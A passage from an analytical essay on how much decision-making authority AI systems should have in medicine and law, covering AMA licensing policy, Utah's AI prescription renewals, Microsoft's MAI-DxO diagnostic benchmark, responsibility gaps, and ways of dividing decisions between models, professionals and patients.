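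In October the AMA published guidance on agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Its central principle is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. Bruce (2026) reports that the guidance also sets out four questions to guide liability and licensure. In November the AMA adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician, which it announced to members under the title *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. It described the policy as drawing a clear line between AI as a tool to support healthcare and the practice of medicine.

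These positions are barely compatible. A system that has earned "clinical authority" is more than an assistive tool in the ordinary sense, because tools don't have authority. The AMA could reply that a hospital may let software perform a task it does well while a licensed doctor remains in charge of the patient's care. Nurses and pharmacists already work with this kind of limited authority, although they hold their own licences.

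The dispute over licences has already reached Congress and the AMA. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. A resolution proposed within the AMA in 2026 called for model state laws against using AI as a substitute for a human prescriber and against licensing AI "providers".

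Supporters of more autonomy mainly cite access and cost. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* lists the partnership's aims as better patient care, more capacity for providers and lower costs. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a doctor to approve a renewal may be harmed. Doctronic charges about $4 for a renewal, far less than an appointment would usually cost a patient without insurance.

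Medical Economics cites a projected US shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. It also repeats a figure from Doctronic's blog that new patients in major cities wait an average of about 26 days for an appointment. The shortage is relevant because doctors who spend less time on routine renewals have more time for other patients. The waiting time is weaker evidence because someone renewing a prescription usually already has a doctor and may not need an appointment. Patients whose doctor has retired or who can't afford to go back would gain most, and they are also the most likely to be overdue for an assessment.

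Utah says it will track whether patients get their medicines on time and keep taking them, as well as safety, satisfaction and cost. These results will be much more informative if the state compares Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renew in the ordinary way. It should also count how many in each group have seen a clinician in the past year, because the board's objection is about missed assessments. If automated renewals lead people to stop seeing doctors, better adherence may not make up for the missed assessments, but the objection is much weaker if those people weren't seeing a doctor anyway.

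A state could authorise a company to perform a narrow task without settling whether software can hold a licence. It could require the company to carry insurance and make named doctors answerable for the results, much as the SRA did with Garfield's solicitors. The AMA might accept this more readily than an AI prescriber, since a physician would still be responsible. But a doctor who answers for 10,000 automated renewals a month can't examine each one, so the state would have to judge them on things the doctor controls, such as which drugs the system may renew, how often they test it, and how quickly they switch it off when it starts to fail.

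## Should a professional keep the final decision when the model is more accurate?

The case for human control was easier to make when models were clearly worse than professionals. The best systems are now better at diagnosis, at least on written cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* on 22 October, of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

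A doctor with the final say can replace the system's answer with their own. If doctors are right in about one in three hard cases and the system is right in five out of six, overriding the system could easily do more harm than good.

### How the study worked

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described the method in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions, orders specific tests and finally commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", has the full published case but reveals a finding only in response to a question or test that would uncover it. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's care would be largely the same.

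If the published case doesn't mention a test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it answered "not available" instead, and people could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. Physicians checked 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems, and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO organises a language model to act as a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to poor-value tests, and one checks for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got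 the diagnosis right for $795.

The 21 doctors in the 2025 version were not allowed to look anything up, because the published cases are online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised this as one of several artificial conditions. The *Science* figures partly address this criticism, since access to references raised the doctors' score by 14 points, less than a quarter of the original 61-point gap. But the doctors still worked alone, and Microsoft did not test specialist teams. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would normally refer the patient to a specialist.

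The simulation has other limits. Every patient in the journal's cases is ill, so the results can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Simulated tests add to the bill but never harm patients or delay treatment. The Gatekeeper gives clear answers in clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget a medicine or leave out a symptom, as many participants did in the Oxford trial. Each case ends with the diagnosis, so the results can't show whether the patients would have recovered.

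In April, researchers from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, published a study of emergency diagnoses in which the gap was smaller. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model, given patients' profiles and histories, was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments, but the company has not announced a start date.

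### The argument for letting the model decide

The argument for giving a model the final say on some matters has five premises:

1. The model makes fewer errors than the professional on the decisions in question.
2. The professional's overrides add more errors than they remove.
3. The model knows as much about the real patient or client as it did about the test cases.
4. The decision has a right answer, and the score counts the errors that matter.
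5. The human veto has no other benefit large enough to justify the extra errors.

If all five are true, the veto harms patients or clients, and a rule that protects it mainly serves the profession.

MAI-DxO's scores are good evidence that it makes fewer errors than a general doctor, though only in simulated cases. But a less accurate doctor can still be a useful reviewer if the doctor and the model tend to make errors on different cases. The scores don't show whether a doctor's review would help, because the doctors and MAI-DxO worked separately.

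The dermatology trial's detection rate of 34% and wrongful override rate of about 10% give a rough idea of what review might do. With these rates, the review formula implies that doctors would lower the accuracy of a model that scored 83% to about 80%, but would raise the accuracy of a model like the one in the Boston study from 67% to about 71%. By this estimate, review would lower accuracy if the model is wrong in less than about 23% of cases.

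The same reviewers could therefore help one model and hurt another, even though both are more accurate than doctors. The calculation also suggests that getting doctors to consult a good model would matter far more than deciding who has the last word. The veto would lower accuracy by about three points, while doctors without the model scored 47 points lower than MAI-DxO on the hard cases. This assumes that doctors would accept the model's advice on a baffling case as readily as the dermatologists did on exam questions, and they might not. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) illustrates the Boston research with a patient who had a blood clot in the lungs and was getting worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working, but the AI model correctly suspected that the patient's history of lupus explained the decline.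 A team confident in its own theory could have rejected the model's correct explanation.

Professionals have a much better reason to override a model when they have information it lacks. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued that statistical formulas often predict better than clinicians, described an exception. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However accurate a model is on average, it can give harmful advice when it lacks a fact like the warfarin missing from the chart summary or the city's ownership of the building in New York.

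In a 1989 review, Meehl and two colleagues concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions to a statistical model's conclusions make too many. If a model has proved more accurate than the doctors who review its output, a clinic could ask a doctor who disagrees with it to name the fact the model lacked, enter it and run the case again. If the doctor has no new fact and weighs the same evidence differently, a second opinion from a specialist would be safer than letting the doctor overrule the model. This would be a bad rule for a weak model, because it would discourage overrides that patients need.

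### Accurate on average, but inconsistent

A model with 83% accuracy might always solve 83% of the cases and always fail on the rest, or it might have an 83% chance of solving each case every time it tries. If the failures are consistent, a clinic can find out which cases the model gets wrong and avoid using it for them. If they are random, the model can fail on any case, and a doctor who tries it once and gets a good answer learns little about whether the next answer will be good.

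*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try and scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to succeed every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%.

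So these models could do the tasks, but not reliably. Occasional random errors would produce a fall of about this size, because a model with a 97% chance of success on each try has an 89% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Over twelve monthly decisions about the same patient, its chance of making no mistake would be 69%. The same arithmetic applies to doctors, so a fair comparison would also give them the same cases more than once.

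The exam's percentages are not error rates for a clinic or law firm, because none of its categories is medical or legal and it includes only questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Asking a model a typed question about two drugs is therefore probably safer than showing it a photograph of a pill bottle.

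Random errors are fairly cheap to find. A clinic can run the model several times on the same case and send it to a doctor if the answers differ. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents a case, far less than the tests cost. They also ran several MAI-DxO panels in parallel and had another panel choose the final diagnosis, which raised accuracy from 81.9% to 85.5% in the 2025 version. Repetition won't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, so the clinic still needs to compare the model's answers with an outside source.

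### What the right diagnosis doesn't settle

Even a perfectly consistent diagnosis doesn't settle how to treat the patient. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, centred their case for human authority on this point in a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* this autumn. According to a summary in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that real patients often differ from the people in clinical trials. A patient may have several illnesses, a difficult home life, or goals that the trial didn't measure.

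Parsons and Rodman write, "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine". Suppose a model correctly concludes that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the drug most likely to clear a patient's infection, and that she would need frequent blood tests because she also takes warfarin. If she lives two hours from the nearest laboratory and can't drive, a slightly less effective drug may be better for her.

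A supporter of the model could reply that someone should include the two-hour journey in the input, or that the model should be designed to prompt for it. That seems right. Much of what people call judgment about a patient's circumstances is just having information about them, and the doctor's advantage will shrink as models get better at collecting that information.

Even with more information, though, someone still has to decide which risks are worth taking. A competent patient may prefer a higher chance of a relapse to a small chance of a serious bleed, and that preference is not an error a more accurate model could correct. This is a reason to give the final decision to the patient rather than the doctor. It supports involving the doctor only if the doctor helps her understand the choice better than a model would, which a hurried doctor may not do.

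Parsons and Rodman's central claim is about accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows." They think a clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. That is plausible, but the clinician also weighs their own legal risk, which can lead to unnecessary tests as well as careful thought.

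They also write that ownership is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome. A doctor who approves forty drafts an hour has a stake in the outcomes but can't reason about each one. Their argument therefore supports giving doctors enough time to think about a decision, but doesn't support having a busy doctor just sign at the end.

People can also question and discipline a professional, but they can't discipline a model. A regulator can instead demand test results from the company that makes the model, fine it or make it withdraw the product. When a fault affects many patients, this may work better than disciplining doctors one at a time.

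Widespread use of a model is also a reason for caution. If a thousand clinics defer to the same model, they will all make its consistent mistakes, whereas doctors deciding independently make different ones. A colleague or the patient's next doctor may notice one doctor's odd prescription, but an error that everybody makes can start to look like normal practice. Some independent human decisions are therefore worth keeping, even if they are slightly less accurate on average, because people can compare the model's output with them.

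### Signing without being able to check

The argument from accountability is weakest when the professional who signs can't judge the answer. Philosophers call one version of this problem a responsibility gap, an idea Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. As *Irresponsible Counselors* summarises it, learning systems are so opaque and unpredictable that it is hard to hold their designers or operators fully responsible for a particular outcome. We usually blame people for harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. Suppose the developer tested its model well, the hospital chose it because it outperformed the hospital's own doctors, and the doctor had no way to see that this answer was wrong. If a patient dies as a result, no one both controlled the outcome and can fairly be blamed for it.

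Critics reply that people control the decision to release or buy an unpredictable system. The law can already hold someone liable without proof of carelessness. For example, a person who keeps a tiger is generally liable if it mauls a visitor, however good the cage was. A similar rule for these systems would compensate the patient's family, but it would not establish that a particular person had done wrong, which some families also want.

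The opposite failure is the "liability sink", the person at the end of the chain who takes blame that belongs elsewhere. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Much of the blame fell on them. The operator of the Uber test car also fits the description.

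A hospital that doesn't know who answers for a model's decisions can make a doctor sign each one. The doctor is then responsible on paper but has no more control over the decisions than before.

If nobody had real control over the result, the doctor's signature doesn't change that, and responsibility should start with the people who chose the system, tested it and set the workload. If the doctor is a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled, it is unfair to punish them as if they had decided freely. Neither argument excuses everyone who signs. A law firm partner who has no time to read the cases in a brief can refuse to file it, and is to blame if they sign it anyway. A junior doctor whose clinic schedules two minutes per case has much less choice.

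A doctor's signature can also mislead the patient. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites research that treats algorithmic advice as a "credence good", something whose quality the buyer can't observe directly. People judge it by surface features such as a confident tone or a professional-looking screen. A doctor's signature is an even stronger signal of quality, but it is a false signal if the doctor checked nothing. Signing for particular checks would be more honest. For instance, a doctor could sign that they confirmed the medicines and allergies with the patient but did not assess the diagnosis independently.

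More time solves the problem only if the signer has the knowledge to use it. A family doctor could study one of the journal's cases all afternoon and still not think of the right disease. But confirming a diagnosis is often easier than coming up with it. In the hand sanitiser case, a blood test showed raised acetone, and a doctor who had never considered hand sanitiser could have read the result. When a model suggests something beyond the doctor's expertise, the doctor can still keep real control over what happens next by insisting on a confirming test or a specialist's opinion before starting a risky treatment.

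### Dividing the decision

Several arrangements fall between a human veto on everything and a model that decides everything.

| Arrangement | Medical example | Legal example | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model decides within set limits | It renews a blood pressure tablet at the same dose if recent test results are normal | It enters the three-year deadline if property records show a private owner | The limits are too wide, or a record is out of date |
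| The human decides on values | It estimates the chances of cure and harm, and the patient chooses with a doctor's help | It estimates the chance of winning, and the client decides whether to settle | The choice and wording of the options steer the decision |
| The human handles exceptions only | A doctor sees the patients the system refers | A solicitor takes over when a customer disputes a debt | The system doesn't recognise an exception |

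Letting a model decide within set limits is the easiest arrangement to test, because an error rate is meaningful when the task is narrow. It also sensibly places responsibility on the people who set the limits and decided that the evidence was good enough. Doctronic's automated prescription renewals in Utah are an attempt at this. Ordinary software should enforce the limits where possible, because a fixed rule that sends every patient on warfarin to a doctor works the same way each time, while a language model might refer a patient one day and approve the same request the next.

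Leaving values to humans fits what Parsons and Rodman want, but facts and values are hard to separate. A 3% risk of serious bleeding is the same as a 97% chance of avoiding it, yet patients may react differently to the two descriptions. If a list of treatments leaves out waiting for a week, part of the choice has already been made for the patient. The professional therefore needs authority over which options are listed and how the model describes them, and the patient needs to know that they can ask for other options.

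Sending only exceptions to a human saves the most time. If MAI-DxO's results held in practice, it would make more sense to send a general doctor cases where a fact is missing, where the sources conflict, or where the choice depends on what the patient wants. Clinics and firms often assume that the exceptions should be the hard cases, but those are where the model's advantage over a general doctor is greatest. MAI-DxO led doctors with references by 47 points on the very hard cases and by 33 on the emergency cases. Difficult diagnoses should go to a specialist, whom Microsoft's study did not compare with the system.

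### Legal questions without an answer key

Microsoft could score MAI-DxO because each published case comes with an established diagnosis. Some legal questions also have established answers, such as whether a case exists or whether the 90-day notice rule covers a building the city owns. A firm could test a model against its lawyers on these questions and, if the model did better, let it decide them within limits.

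Many other questions get an answer only if a court rules on them, and most disputes settle first. A firm could check a model's predictions in the cases that reach judgment, by seeing whether clients win about 60% of the cases it gives a 60% chance of success. But the cases that go to trial are not typical of those that settle, so accurate predictions at trial wouldn't prove that the model's advice on settlement was sound.

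Even with a perfect prediction, the right choice depends on the client's circumstances and goals. Suppose the city offers the New York client $60,000. At trial he would have a 60% chance of winning $120,000 and would pay $15,000 in costs whether he won or lost, so a trial is worth $57,000 on average ($72,000 minus $15,000), slightly less than the offer. A client who is behind on his rent might accept, while one who can afford to lose might refuse because he wants a public finding that the city neglected the steps. Either choice can be reasonable, and under the ABA's Model Rules the client decides whether to settle. The lawyer's job is to make sure that the estimate is based on the right facts and that the client understands it. A model could also help the client check the lawyer's advice, since a lawyer who is paid a percentage of the recovery may prefer a quick settlement.

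Accurate predictions of court rulings mostly follow existing law, so they tend to count against arguments for changing it. In 1961 a Florida judge refused to appoint a lawyer for Clarence Gideon, who was on trial for breaking into a pool hall and couldn't afford one. A 1942 Supreme Court decision supported the judge, so an accurate forecast would have given Gideon little chance on appeal. In 1963 the Court overruled that decision and held that states must provide lawyers in serious criminal cases to defendants who can't afford them. If a model's forecast decided which appeals lawyers could file, courts would hear fewer arguments like Gideon's. A lawyer can accept a forecast that an appeal will probably fail and still file it because the client wants to take the chance.
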